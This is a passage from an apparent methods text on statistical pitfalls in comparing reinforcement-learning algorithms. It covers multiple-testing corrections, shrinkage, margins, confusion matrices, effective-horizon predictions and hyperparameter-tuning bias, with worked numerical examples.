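A second pattern that vanished comes from supervised learning. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, describe a competition entry that picks the one true statement about an image out of three. They had trained it on four amounts of data with the same seed, and more data seemed to help up to 2,600 examples. After the competition, they repeated all four sizes with three new seeds.

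| Training examples | Error rate, original seed | Average error rate, three fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 3.97% |
| 2,348 | 3.9% | 4.03% |
| 2,600 | 3.5% | 4.07% |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 4.07% |

With the original seed, going from 2,000 to 2,348 examples reduced error by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 2.0. That interval excludes zero, but it accounts only for chance in the choice of test images, not in training. With the fresh seeds, going from 2,000 to 2,600 examples increased error by an average of 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from a decrease of about 0.8 to an increase of about 1.0. This rules out the 1.4-point improvement seen with the original seed, but more data could still reduce error by half a point. Hoque and Hossain likewise warn that three seeds can rule out only large effects.

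A boundary between settings can persist when the experiment is rerun with new seeds. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, studied training that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Such training tends to collapse, so that the model gives almost only one answer. An exploration term can prevent this if its coefficient is large enough. Hwang and Hwang derived two boundaries for the coefficient from the equations of the training process. Below the lower boundary, every run should collapse, and above the upper one, even a collapsed model should recover. Between the two, the outcome depends on the starting point. They made these predictions without fitting any parameters to the experiments.

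For one small network, the predicted boundaries were 0.143 and 0.283. Hwang and Hwang repeated their experiments on this network and on a language model, changing only the seeds. None of the 132 new runs that tested a boundary violated the predictions, including those at 0.14, only 2% below the lower boundary. Between the boundaries, individual seeds did shift the observed thresholds by one grid step.

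These regimes concern whether one training method collapses, not which of two algorithms is better, and they were unusually easy to confirm. The theory predicted the boundaries, so nobody had to find them by looking at a map. The outcomes were also far apart, and no run in these tests ended with between 30% and 70% of its states or questions collapsed. The boundary was less sharp on free-form mathematics problems, where the theory is only approximate. At one coefficient below the predicted threshold, two of three runs collapsed and the third was still drifting towards collapse when training ended.

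### Limiting false discoveries

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to correct for testing many cells, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. With 100 cells, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0005. This keeps the chance of even one false win below 5%, but misses many real differences.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, is less strict. It limits the **false-discovery rate**, which is the expected share of false claims among all the claims made:

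1. Sort the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank $k$ with the threshold $0.05 \times k/M$.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Declare a difference for that rank and every lower one.

Here is the procedure for ten invented p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
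| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.020 | No |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.049 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.050 | No |

The highest rank that passes is 5, so five differences count as significant. Rank 4 is among them, although its p-value is above its own threshold. Without a correction, seven differences would count as significant, and with Bonferroni only two would.

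If the tests are independent, the false-discovery rate is at most 5%. In a grid with no true differences, every discovery is false, so the chance of any false win falls from 99.4% to 5%. But a single real difference in a grid of 100 cells needs p ≤ 0.0005. With five runs of each algorithm, the observed gap would have to be about 5.6 standard errors, instead of the 2.3 needed at an uncorrected 5% threshold. A permutation test can't reach that p-value with five runs of each algorithm, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.0079. At least 16 cells would have to reach that minimum before any could pass.

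The correction is also valid only if each p-value accounts for variation between training runs. In *TANDEM* (2026), which compares ways of training teams of agents, each table cell contains one trained policy per method, and the test compares those policies over 100 evaluation episodes. The test therefore can't measure how much results vary between training runs, and *TANDEM* limits its conclusions to the particular runs it tested. A map built from such cells could be full of p-values small enough to survive the correction even if the two algorithms were equally good.

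In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested which of 60 competition mathematics problems a language model solved more often after training, and controlled the false-discovery rate. For a model trained on its own majority answers, they found improvement on 19 problems with one training seed and on only 4 with each of two others. Their test accounted for random variation in the sampled answers but not for variation between training runs.

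### Shrinking the gaps

Corrections for multiple tests decide which cells to believe, but leave the estimates unchanged. Significant estimates from few runs are usually exaggerated, and the most striking cells in a grid are the most exaggerated. Shrinkage deals with this by pulling each observed gap towards the overall mean:

$$\text{shrunk gap} = \bar{\Delta} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}\,(\hat{\Delta} - \bar{\Delta}),$$

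where τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between settings. Suppose the overall mean is zero, τ is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The fraction is then $0.0025/0.0125 = 0.2$, so an observed gap of 0.25 shrinks to 0.05. True gaps of 0.25 would be extremely rare in such a grid, while chance errors of 0.20 are fairly common, so most of the observed gap is probably noise.

If the true gaps follow a bell curve, the shrunk estimate has an uncertainty of about 0.045. The probability that A is better in that setting by any amount is then about 87%, although an ordinary test gives p = 0.012. With ten times as many runs, the fraction would rise to 0.71 and shrinkage would matter much less.

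To estimate τ, the researcher subtracts the squared standard error from the variance of the observed gaps and takes the square root. Here the variance is about 0.0125 and the squared standard error is 0.01, which leaves 0.0025 and gives a τ of about 0.05. This estimate is rough even with 100 settings. Values of τ from zero to about 0.08 would be compatible with the data, so it is worth repeating the calculation with several values.

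### Borrowing information about the spread

In genomics, a microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, so a study may test thousands of hypotheses with only two or three arrays per group. McCarthy and Smyth (2009), in *Testing significance relative to a fold-change threshold is a TREAT*, developed a test that combines a margin with better estimates of the spread. A gene corresponds to a setting in a reinforcement-learning grid, and an array to a run.

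TREAT pulls each gene's variance towards a typical value:

$$\tilde{s}^2 = \frac{d_0\,s_0^2 + d\,s^2}{d_0 + d}.$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance from the gene's own data, with $d$ degrees of freedom, and $s_0^2$ is the typical variance across all genes. $d_0$ determines how much weight $s_0^2$ gets, and it is larger when the genes' true variances are more similar.

Suppose two algorithms have three runs each in a setting, so $d = 4$. Each algorithm's scores happen to agree closely across its runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points, while the typical standard deviation across the grid is 5. An observed gap of 6 points between the algorithms is significant in an ordinary t-test, with p = 0.02. If $d_0$ is 4, the adjusted standard deviation is 3.8, and the p-value rises to 0.09 even though the test now has eight degrees of freedom instead of four. The original result was significant mainly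 because a few runs agreed by chance. In a setting with an unusually large spread, the adjustment lowers the standard deviation and can reveal a difference that an ordinary test would miss.

The second part of TREAT is a minimum-effect test. Its p-value is the sum of the probabilities in the two tails of the t-distribution, one beyond $(|\hat{\Delta}| - \delta)/\text{SE}$ and the other beyond $(|\hat{\Delta}| + \delta)/\text{SE}$, where SE is computed from the adjusted standard deviation. In the example, a margin of $\delta = 2$ points raises the p-value from 0.09 to 0.13.

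McCarthy and Smyth simulated 1,000 experiments with 15,000 genes and two arrays per group, then measured how well several methods ranked the genes whose activity truly changed by more than a factor of 1.5. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ordinary t-test scored 0.953, the t-test with adjusted variances 0.992 and TREAT 0.997. Ranking by observed change alone also scored 0.997. Most of the improvement therefore came from not relying on individual variance estimates, and the margin added less. But ranking by observed change gives no p-values, so it can't show how far down the list the results are reliable.

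Pooling variances is riskier in reinforcement learning, because the spread can depend on how well an algorithm is doing. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studies four algorithms that learn to reach goals from fixed datasets. It describes the variance between seeds as small, averaging 0.0025 to 0.0043 in its four environments, which means standard deviations of 5 to 7 percentage points of success. With only a few runs, noise that size could easily explain a gap of 5 points but not one of 40. But for two of the algorithms, the more successful configurations often varied more. Near the limit of what an algorithm can learn, some runs succeed and others fail, so the spread can be much larger. Pooling would then understate the noise in the settings where people most often look for a boundary.

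### What a margin does to a grid

A margin helps less against chance patterns than it might seem. Suppose again that there are no true differences, each observed gap has a standard error of 0.10, and the margin is 0.05. If we colour only the cells where the observed gap exceeds the margin in either direction, about 62 of the 100 are still coloured.

Requiring a gap to be both significant and larger than the 0.05 margin leaves about five false wins, the same number as without the margin, because a gap must already exceed 0.196 to be significant. A minimum-effect test requires a gap of at least 0.246, which leaves between one and two false wins per grid. These remaining wins are still noise, even though their gaps are about five times the margin.

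With 100 times as many runs, the standard error would be 0.01. If the true gap were 0.03 in every setting, a test against zero would find a significant difference in about 85% of them and colour those cells of the grid. The margin would exclude these trivial differences, but it can't compensate for having few runs.

A margin must therefore be used with a correction for multiple tests. McCarthy and Smyth recommend feeding TREAT's p-values into a procedure such as Benjamini–Hochberg. This is not equivalent to correcting the p-values of ordinary tests and then dropping the small gaps. *edgeR v4*, a current package for analysing genetic sequencing data, warns that such ad hoc filters can fail to control the false-discovery rate.

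McCarthy and Smyth also advise setting the margin low, at a difference that is definitely uninteresting, because an observed difference has to be well above the margin to be significant. In one drug study, testing against a 10% margin identified about as many genes as an earlier analysis that had required an observed change of at least 50%.

### Comparing an algorithm with itself across the grid

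A null grid extends the null comparison to every setting. The researcher trains algorithm A in two separate sets of runs in each cell, then colours the map as if the two sets came from different algorithms. If its patches are as large and numerous as those in the real map, the real map is no evidence of regimes.

Shuffling the algorithm labels gives many null maps without any new training. To test for regimes and not just for an overall winner, the researcher subtracts the average gap from A's scores, shuffles the labels within each setting, adds the gap back to the runs now labelled A, and redraws the map. After 1,000 shuffles, the share of null maps with a patch at least as large as the one in the real map is a p-value for that patch. It takes into account that the patch could have appeared anywhere. Shuffling assumes that, apart from the average gap, the two algorithms' scores have the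 same distribution in each setting, so it can mislead if one algorithm fails much more often.

Wainer did something similar with classifiers in 2016 to choose a margin. For each of 115 datasets, he trained each algorithm on one half and tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. Among the three best algorithms for each dataset, the median difference between an algorithm's two error rates was 0.0112, which he used as the margin. This is a reasonable guide to how much an error rate changes with new data. But half of the differences were larger even though the algorithm was the same, so 0.0112 would be much too low as a threshold for believing a difference on a single dataset.

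Xu and colleagues found that one null comparison is rarely enough. They first used a common rule that counts a problem as newly learned if a model never solved it in 128 attempts before training and solved it at least once afterwards. When they applied this rule to two evaluations of the same untrained model, 7 of 25 problems counted as newly learned. The model had answered each of the seven correctly exactly once, so requiring two correct answers seemed to fix the rule.

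But Xu and colleagues had eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 110 comparisons. Across these, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of the previously unsolved problems as newly learned, and 13.6% in the worst case. Four evaluations would have been too few to measure this reliably, because the estimate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% depending on which four they used. They replaced the rule with a separate test for each problem, which compared the trained model with all the untrained evaluations combined, and controlled the false-discovery rate. When they held out each untrained evaluation in turn and treated it as a trained model, this method found no false improvements in any of the eleven.

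### Fresh runs in the claimed region

The main objection to this caution is that it can hide a real regime, especially a narrow one. Suppose A is truly better by 0.25 in five neighbouring cells and equal to B in the other 95, with a standard error of 0.10 in each cell. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would usually find at most one of the five. Shrinkage would also do badly. The true gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.054 across the grid, so the formula would shrink an observed gap of 0.25 in one of the five to about 0.07. The formula assumes that the gaps vary smoothly around a common mean, which isn't true of a grid with a few large gaps and many zeros.

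The objection is correct, but it justifies collecting more data, not trusting the original map. The researcher can write down which cells belong to the claimed region, train both algorithms there again with new seeds, and test the average gap. With as many new runs per cell as before, the standard error of the average over five cells is $0.10/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.045$. A true gap of 0.25 is more than five standard errors from zero, so the test will almost certainly detect it. This takes only 5% as many runs as the original grid, and a single planned test needs no correction for the other 95 cells.

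Fresh runs in five cells outside the region, which add another 5%, let us test whether the gap is larger inside. The difference between the inside and outside gaps has a standard error of about 0.063, which gives 98% power if the true difference is 0.25. Claiming that B wins outside the region also requires a significant lead for B in the outside runs.

As with screening, the test must exclude the runs that suggested the region. In a grid with no true differences and a standard error of 0.10 per cell, the best of the 80 horizontal triples will have an average lead for A of about 0.13. *RLDISCOVER* avoided this problem by re-evaluating its evolved versions of two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN. Each was the best of many candidates, so its original score was probably inflated. The new scores were lower on seven of nine tasks and higher on the other two.

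If new runs would take too much compute, the researcher can draw the map from half of the existing runs and test the region on the other half. This makes the map noisier, so a narrow regime is easier to miss.

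## Confusion matrices over many settings

A claimed regime is a prediction about which algorithm wins in which settings. Some theories go further and predict the result in every setting from a property of the environment, such as how far ahead an agent has to plan. Researchers often summarise how well these predictions match the results in a table called a confusion matrix.

For each setting, the rule predicts that A is better by more than the margin, that B is, or that neither is. The researcher then trains both algorithms in that setting, and a test on the runs gives a verdict in one of the same three categories. The confusion matrix has a row for each prediction and a column for each verdict, and each cell counts the settings with that combination. The accuracy is the share of settings on the diagonal, where prediction and verdict agree.

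The test's verdict comes from a few noisy runs, so it is sometimes wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this label noise. When the rule's prediction doesn't match the verdict, the rule or the test may be wrong.

### Verdicts against the truth

Suppose that among 200 settings, algorithm A is truly better in 20, B is truly better in 20, and the two are equal in the other 160. The researcher uses a two-sided test at the 5% level that has 30% power to detect each real difference. The table shows the expected counts.

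| Truth | Verdict: A | Verdict: neither | Verdict: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 6 | 14 | 0 | 20 |
| Neither | 4 | 152 | 4 | 160 |
| B is better | 0 | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 180 | 10 | 200 |

The test reports ten wins for A, of which four are false, and misses 28 of the 40 real differences. It is correct in 164 of the 200 settings, or 82%, but answering "neither" every time, without training anything, would be correct in 80%.

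Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the verdicts had the same totals but were unrelated to the truth. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the example, the truth is "A" in 10% of settings and the verdict in 5%, so both would be "A" by chance in 0.5%. The same goes for B, and both would be "neither" in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. That gives $p_e = 0.73$ and

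$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.73}{1 - 0.73} \approx 0.33.$$

With 80% power, the test would give 20 wins for A, four of them still false. It would miss only eight real differences, with an accuracy of 92% and a kappa of 0.76. More runs therefore add true wins without removing false ones. Controlling the false-discovery rate would remove many false wins, but the test would then miss more real differences unless the number of runs also rose.

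Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on how common each category is. If A were truly better in 80 settings, B in 80 and neither in 40, the same test with 30% power would have a kappa of 0.24 instead of 0.33, even though it would be just as reliable in each kind of setting.

### A perfect rule can lose to a constant guess

Now suppose a theory predicts the true winner in all 200 settings. The researcher doesn't know the true winners, so they can only compare the predictions with the verdicts.

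| Rule | Agreement with the truth | With verdicts at 30% power | With verdicts at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect theory | 100% | 82% | 92% |
| Always "neither" | 80% | 90% | 80% |

With 30% power, the useless constant guess scores 8 points higher than the perfect rule. Their predictions differ only in the 40 settings with a real difference, where the perfect rule is marked correct if the test detects the difference and the constant guess is marked correct if the test misses it. So the constant guess scores higher whenever power is below 50%, however common real differences are.

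Kappa correctly ranks the perfect theory above the constant guess, which always gets zero. But the perfect theory gets only 0.33 at 30% power, so a reader who expects a good theory to score near 1 would dismiss it. If a second team repeated the whole experiment with new runs, its verdicts would predict the first team's even less well, matching them in 84% of settings with a kappa of only 0.13.

Noisy labels lower the scores of good classifiers in other fields too. In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022), a random forest classifier had an accuracy of 0.90 on the smaller datasets when scored against correct labels, and 0.82 when scored against labels with errors. In the noisiest scenario of *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021), a classifier that matched the truth 99% of the time matched a simulated panel of five human raters only 88% of the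 time. Larger panels bring the measured score closer to the true one, as more runs do here.

If the power is roughly known, a researcher can partly correct for the noise. Suppose a rule predicts a win for A in 20 settings and the verdict is "A" in four of them. If a fraction $q$ of the 20 are real wins for A and the rest are ties, the expected share of "A" verdicts is $0.30\,q + 0.025\,(1-q)$. Setting this equal to 0.20 gives $q \approx 0.64$, so the rule is probably right far more often than 20% of the time. But this estimate is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for a share of four in 20 is 6% to 44%, so $q$ could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 1.

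### A different margin changes the score

Even with infinitely many runs, the accuracy depends on the margin. In another invented set of 200 settings, A is truly ahead by 8 points in 20 settings and by 3 points in 30. B is ahead by the same amounts in as many others, and the remaining 100 are exact ties. For each algorithm, a rule predicts the right winner in 16 of the 20 settings with an 8-point lead and in 12 of the 30 with a 3-point lead, and predicts "neither" in the rest. Among the ties, it predicts "neither" in 80, A in 10 and B in 10.

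| Margin | Settings that are truly "neither" | Accuracy of the rule | Always "neither" | Kappa of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 100 | 68% | 50% | 0.46 |
| 5 points | 160 | 74% | 80% | 0.44 |
| 10 points | 200 | 62% | 100% | 0 |

The rule's predictions are the same in every row. Raising the margin from 2 to 5 points reclassifies the 60 small gaps as "neither", and the rule's accuracy rises because it had predicted "neither" for 36 of them. But the rule goes from 18 points ahead of the constant guess to 6 points behind it. An author who reported only the accuracy could make the theory look better by choosing the larger margin.

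With real runs, a larger margin also lowers the power of the minimum-effect test, so more verdicts become "neither". Both effects make any rule that rarely predicts a winner look better.

### Rules, families and undecided verdicts

Researchers often derive a rule from the same results it is supposed to predict. Suppose a researcher orders 20 settings by the amount of noise in the environment and looks for a threshold below which algorithm A wins and above which B wins. If the algorithms are equally good in every setting, each is equally likely to be the observed winner. The best threshold will still match about 13 of the 20 winners on average, an accuracy of 66%. On new runs in the same settings, it would match ten on average.

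The researcher can fix this by using separate runs to find the rule and to score it. This removes the shared noise, but it doesn't show that the rule works in new settings. A rule that just listed the true winner in each of the 20 settings would still score well. If the claim is about new environments, the researcher also has to leave some environments out when fitting the rule and score it on those.

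Near-duplicates can defeat that precaution. If the same maze appears in three sizes, a rule fitted to two of them is barely tested on new data when it is applied to the third. The researcher should therefore hold out all versions of an environment together. To compute intervals for accuracy and kappa, the bootstrap should likewise draw whole families of related settings with replacement, keep every setting in each family drawn, and recompute both measures each time. Resampling single settings makes the intervals too narrow, for the same reason that a test on related settings produces too many false positives.

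The category "neither" also combines two verdicts that an equivalence test separates, "practically the same" and "undecided". In the first example, the test with 30% power put 180 settings in this category, including 28 with a real difference. If the margin equals the size of the real differences, it is about 1.4 standard errors at 30% power. A 90% interval extends 1.6 standard errors to each side, so it can never fit inside the margin, and all 180 settings are undecided. At 80% power, with the same margin, about 122 of the 160 settings without a significant difference would count as practically the same, and 38 would be undecided.

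A prediction of "neither" should count as correct only when the verdict is "practically the same". The undecided settings belong in a fourth column, outside the accuracy calculation. The accuracy then describes only the remaining settings, which tend to be the easy ones, with large gaps or little noise, so readers need to know how many settings were left out.

### Predicting whether PPO and DQN succeed

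In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) made the best-known attempt to predict from an environment's structure whether deep reinforcement learning will succeed. They collected 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on Procgen games and 33 on small grid worlds. They shortened most of them so that a program could list every state, up to 100 million per environment, and compute the best possible return exactly. They then trained PPO and DQN for five million steps in each environment and counted an algorithm as successful if it found an optimal policy.

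In about two thirds of the environments, an agent acts optimally by always choosing the action that gives the highest average return if every later action in the episode is random. Predicting that PPO succeeds in exactly these environments gives the following confusion matrix.

| | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Property holds, so the rule predicts success | 80 | 24 |
| Property fails, so the rule predicts failure | 15 | 36 |

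The rule is right in 116 environments (75%), while always predicting success would be right in 95 (61%). Kappa is 0.45. The rule correctly predicts 84% of the successes but only 60% of the failures.

The effective horizon generalises this property. An agent can look further ahead by trying every sequence of its next $k$ actions, finishing the episode at random $m$ times after each sequence, and picking the first action of the sequence with the best average. If there are $a$ possible actions and $m$ is just large enough for this to find an optimal policy at least half the time, the effective horizon is

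$$H = k + \log_a m,$$

using whichever $k$ makes it smallest. The procedure then takes $T^2 a^H$ steps in total, where $T$ is the length of an episode. Laidlaw and colleagues predicted success wherever an upper bound on this number was below a threshold.

They also reported the AUROC, which here is the probability that the predicted number of steps is lower for a random environment where the algorithm succeeded than for a random one where it failed. For comparison, they predicted whether one algorithm would succeed from the number of steps the other needed. The first row of the table follows from their counts.

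| Predictor | Accuracy for PPO | AUROC for PPO | Accuracy for DQN | AUROC for DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict success | 61% | 0.50 | 75% | 0.50 |
| Worst-case bound from theory | 63% | 0.57 | 76% | 0.67 |
| Effective horizon | 86% | 0.92 | 86% | 0.92 |
| The other algorithm's results | 85% | 0.84 | 99% | 0.86 |

The effective horizon is equally accurate for PPO and DQN, but it beats a constant guess by 25 points for PPO and only about 10 points for DQN. It predicts PPO's success about as well as DQN's results do, which is impressive for a number computed without training a neural network.

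The 99% accuracy must be an error or refer to a subset of the 155 environments. PPO succeeded in 95, DQN in 117 and at least one of them in 119, so both succeeded in 93 and both failed in 36. In the 60 environments where PPO failed, its results don't distinguish the 24 where DQN succeeded from the 36 where DQN failed. Any threshold on PPO's results therefore gets at least 24 environments wrong, so its accuracy in predicting DQN's success can't exceed 131 out of 155, or 85%. The AUROC of 0.86 is consistent with the counts.

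A good theory can beat the yardstick, because the other algorithm's results are noisy and the two algorithms really differ. In the invented example, the perfect rule beat the repeated experiment.

### How far to trust the 86%

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same 155 environments. This probably inflated the result very little, because they fitted only one number. The threshold for the worst-case bound, which carries hardly any information about PPO, was chosen the same way, and the bound beat the constant guess by just 2 points.

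The labels are a larger concern. For each algorithm, the researchers tried more than one hyperparameter setting with five seeds each and kept the setting with the lowest median number of steps to an optimal policy. An algorithm therefore counts as successful if at least three of five runs succeed with any setting. Suppose there are two settings, and each run has a 40% chance of succeeding with either. The study defines success as at least a 50% chance, so this algorithm should be labeled a failure, but it would be labeled a success 53% of the time. Environments where nearly all runs succeed or nearly all fail don't have this problem.

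Many of the environments are also related. Breakout and Freeway each appear with eight different episode lengths, from 10 to 200 steps, and some Procgen games contribute several levels. If all 155 environments were independent, the 95% interval for an accuracy of 86% would be about ±5 points. If they contained only as much information as 60 independent environments, it would be about ±9 points. Still, the bound on Breakout's effective horizon rises from 4 with 10-step episodes to 115 with 200-step episodes, so a theory can fail on one version and succeed on another.

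A harder test is to predict what happens when only an environment's rewards change. Laidlaw and colleagues added intermediate rewards to their grid worlds and predicted how much faster the algorithms would learn. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, compared with 0.81 and 0.74 between predicted and actual steps across different environments. For DQN, an older measure that ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps predicted the change better, with a correlation of 0.70.

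In a 30-step version of Pong, the effective-horizon theory predicts about 5 billion steps of training, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the networks learned to hit the ball and then reused that skill. The theory doesn't account for such reuse because it treats every moment as a new problem.

### Difficulty is not the same as the winner

The effective horizon gives each environment one number, regardless of the algorithm used. It can predict that an environment will be hard for both algorithms, but without further assumptions it can't predict which will do better. In 26 of the 155 environments, exactly one of the two algorithms succeeded. It was DQN in 24 of them, so always choosing DQN would have missed a successful algorithm in only two.

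That advice would have failed on a slightly different benchmark. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness to the same 155 environments by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. PPO now solved 96 environments and DQN solved 76, so the overall winner changed. The rank correlation between the numbers of steps the two algorithms needed was 0.48, compared with 0.77 in the original study. The new study required the average return over 100 episodes to reach the optimum, so the numbers of environments solved aren't strictly comparable between the two studies.

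Later tests suggest that measures of difficulty work less well outside the collection used to develop them. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) used the effective horizon and two other measures to predict DQN's regret, the total return it loses during training by not acting optimally. They varied four kinds of environment and gave the agent either an image or a list of numbers describing the state. One linear model for all the environments explained only 9% of the variance in regret. Separate models for each kind of environment explained 65%, but these had 20 parameters in total, and the researchers scored them on the same data used to fit them.

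The form of the observations had a large effect. In simple grid worlds, DQN did worse with images than with numbers, while in versions of Freeway and Breakout it did better with images. The effective horizon is the same for both kinds of observation, so it can't explain the difference.

Researchers can avoid noisy labels by testing a measure on cases where they already know the answer. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) does this with simulated robot arms that have to reach a target. An arm with two joints is harder to control than an arm with one, and a reward given only at the target is harder to learn from than one that grows as the arm gets closer. One published measure of difficulty, based on the returns of networks with random weights, rated the two-joint arm as easier. A related measure rated the reward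 given only at the target as easier.

### Predicting which algorithm suits an environment

The survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (2022) traces the idea of choosing an algorithm from the features of a problem, known as algorithm selection, to work by Rice in 1976. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) studied this choice theoretically for learning from fixed datasets. They found that reinforcement learning can do much better than imitating the recorded actions when rewards are rare or the data are noisy, even if experts produced the data.

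Omi and colleagues used their comparison of ten algorithms on 57 datasets to build a tool for choosing algorithms. A random forest predicts each algorithm's score from features such as episode length and data source, and the tool recommends three algorithms to try. To test it, they grouped the datasets into 30 families of environments and held out one family at a time, excluding it from both training and tuning. They compared the tool with always recommending the three algorithms with the best average on the remaining datasets.

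| | Best three on average | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations include the true winner | 47.4% | 63.2% |
| Score lost by using the best of the three | 0.091 | 0.030 |

The lost score is on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the average return in the dataset. The reduction of 0.061 has a 95% interval from 0.011 to 0.130, calculated by resampling families. The advantage is therefore probably real, but it could be very small.

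Measuring the loss in return avoids some of the problems of a confusion matrix. If two algorithms are nearly tied, picking the wrong one counts as a complete miss in the matrix but barely reduces the return. The loss also needs no margin. Noise still affects it, because the highest of ten noisy scores tends to overstate how good the best algorithm is.

Which forest did better depended on what data was held out. In the main test, a second kind of forest, ExtraTrees, did slightly better than the random forest, losing only 0.023. Omi and colleagues then held out all data from one type of source at a time, such as all recordings of people. On the 25 datasets in this test, the random forest's recommendations included the winner 64% of the time, compared with 28% for ExtraTrees and 32% for the three best on average. A researcher who ran only the main test might have chosen ExtraTrees, which did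 much worse on unfamiliar types of source.

### What to publish beside the table

Readers need the count in every cell, because they can't recover the counts from an accuracy or a kappa. They also need two rates for each category. For A, these are the share of its verdict wins that the rule predicted and the share of its predicted wins that the verdicts confirmed. Each rate needs an interval because it is often based on few settings. If the rule predicted 12 of A's 20 verdict wins, the 95% interval is 36% to 81% even if the settings are independent. Where settings are related, the interval should be calculated by family.

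A report should give the score of the best constant guess next to the accuracy. It also helps to estimate what a perfect rule would score, by simulating the experiment with plausible gaps and the actual number of runs. A kappa of 0.25 is poor if a perfect rule would score 0.9, but good if a perfect rule would score only 0.33.

Finally, the table should appear at several margins, such as half, one and two times the planned margin, each time with the undecided settings in their own column. The main result is still the one at the planned margin. If the rule beats the constant guess only at one of the other margins, the experiment doesn't support the rule.

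## Choices outside the test that change the result

A t-test can show that two sets of scores differ by more than noise would explain, but it doesn't account for how the scores were produced. If a researcher spends a week tuning one algorithm and runs the other with its default hyperparameters, a valid test will correctly show that the tuned algorithm beats the untuned one. Extra runs would measure that difference more precisely, but they wouldn't show which algorithm is better when both are tuned equally. Such choices arise at every stage of a study, from tuning the algorithms to deciding which runs to publish.

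### Unequal tuning

Suppose two algorithms are equally good, and each one's true mean scores across hyperparameter configurations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A researcher tries 50 configurations of a new algorithm and 5 of the baseline. Even if the researcher always identifies the best configuration, the best of 50 will on average be about 22.5 points above the mean configuration, and the best of 5 about 11.6 points above it. The new algorithm therefore leads by about 11 points. Fresh seeds will confirm this lead because the chosen configuration really is better, so the lead can be removed only by searching equally for both algorithms.

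Tuning hyperparameters on the same seeds used for the reported results causes a different error, which fresh seeds do reveal. The search favours configurations that were lucky on the tuning seeds. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) measured how much luck can contribute. They tuned PPO on Acrobot, a task in which a two-link arm has to swing itself up. The score is roughly the number of steps the arm needs, so lower is better. The search methods included random search and DEHB, which tries many configurations in short runs and continues only the promising ones.

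| Search method | Tuning seeds | Cost on the tuning seeds | Cost on ten new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 5 | 89 | 117 |

On the tuning seeds, DEHB looked slightly better than random search. On new seeds, its configurations did five to six times worse than they had on the tuning seeds, and random search did much better than DEHB. An Acrobot episode stops after 500 steps, so a cost of 465 means most attempts failed. These are averages over only five searches, but with five tuning seeds the difference on new seeds is much too large to be noise.

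Tuning on more seeds didn't help DEHB here. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over seeds makes the search harder. It is safer to report every algorithm's results only on seeds that weren't used for tuning. Comparing a new method on its tuning seeds with a baseline on new seeds would favor the new method, because only its score would benefit from luck in tuning.

The number of tuning runs is worth reporting but is an imperfect measure of effort. The published hyperparameters of IDAAC, an algorithm for Procgen games, came from a search with 810 runs. Eimer and colleagues tuned IDAAC on three of these games with 64 runs of DEHB, a hyperparameter search method, and the resulting configurations did at least as well on average as the published ones. A fair comparison therefore needs similar search methods as well as similar budgets.

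### The same hyperparameters for everyone

When all algorithms are given the same hyperparameters, the shared values may suit some algorithms better than others. *CRAX* compares methods that have to earn reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. Several build on PPO and use its clip parameter, which limits how far one update can change the policy, but another method, FOCOPS, has no clip parameter. The default clip value of 0.3 came from software tuned for locomotion without a safety limit.

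The benchmark's experiments varied one hyperparameter at a time, with three runs for each value. These are the rewards for pushing a block to a target.

| Method | Clip 0.3 (default) | Clip 0.2 | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 25.3 | 74.7 | 81.2 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 | 75.3 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 66.7 | 82.1 |

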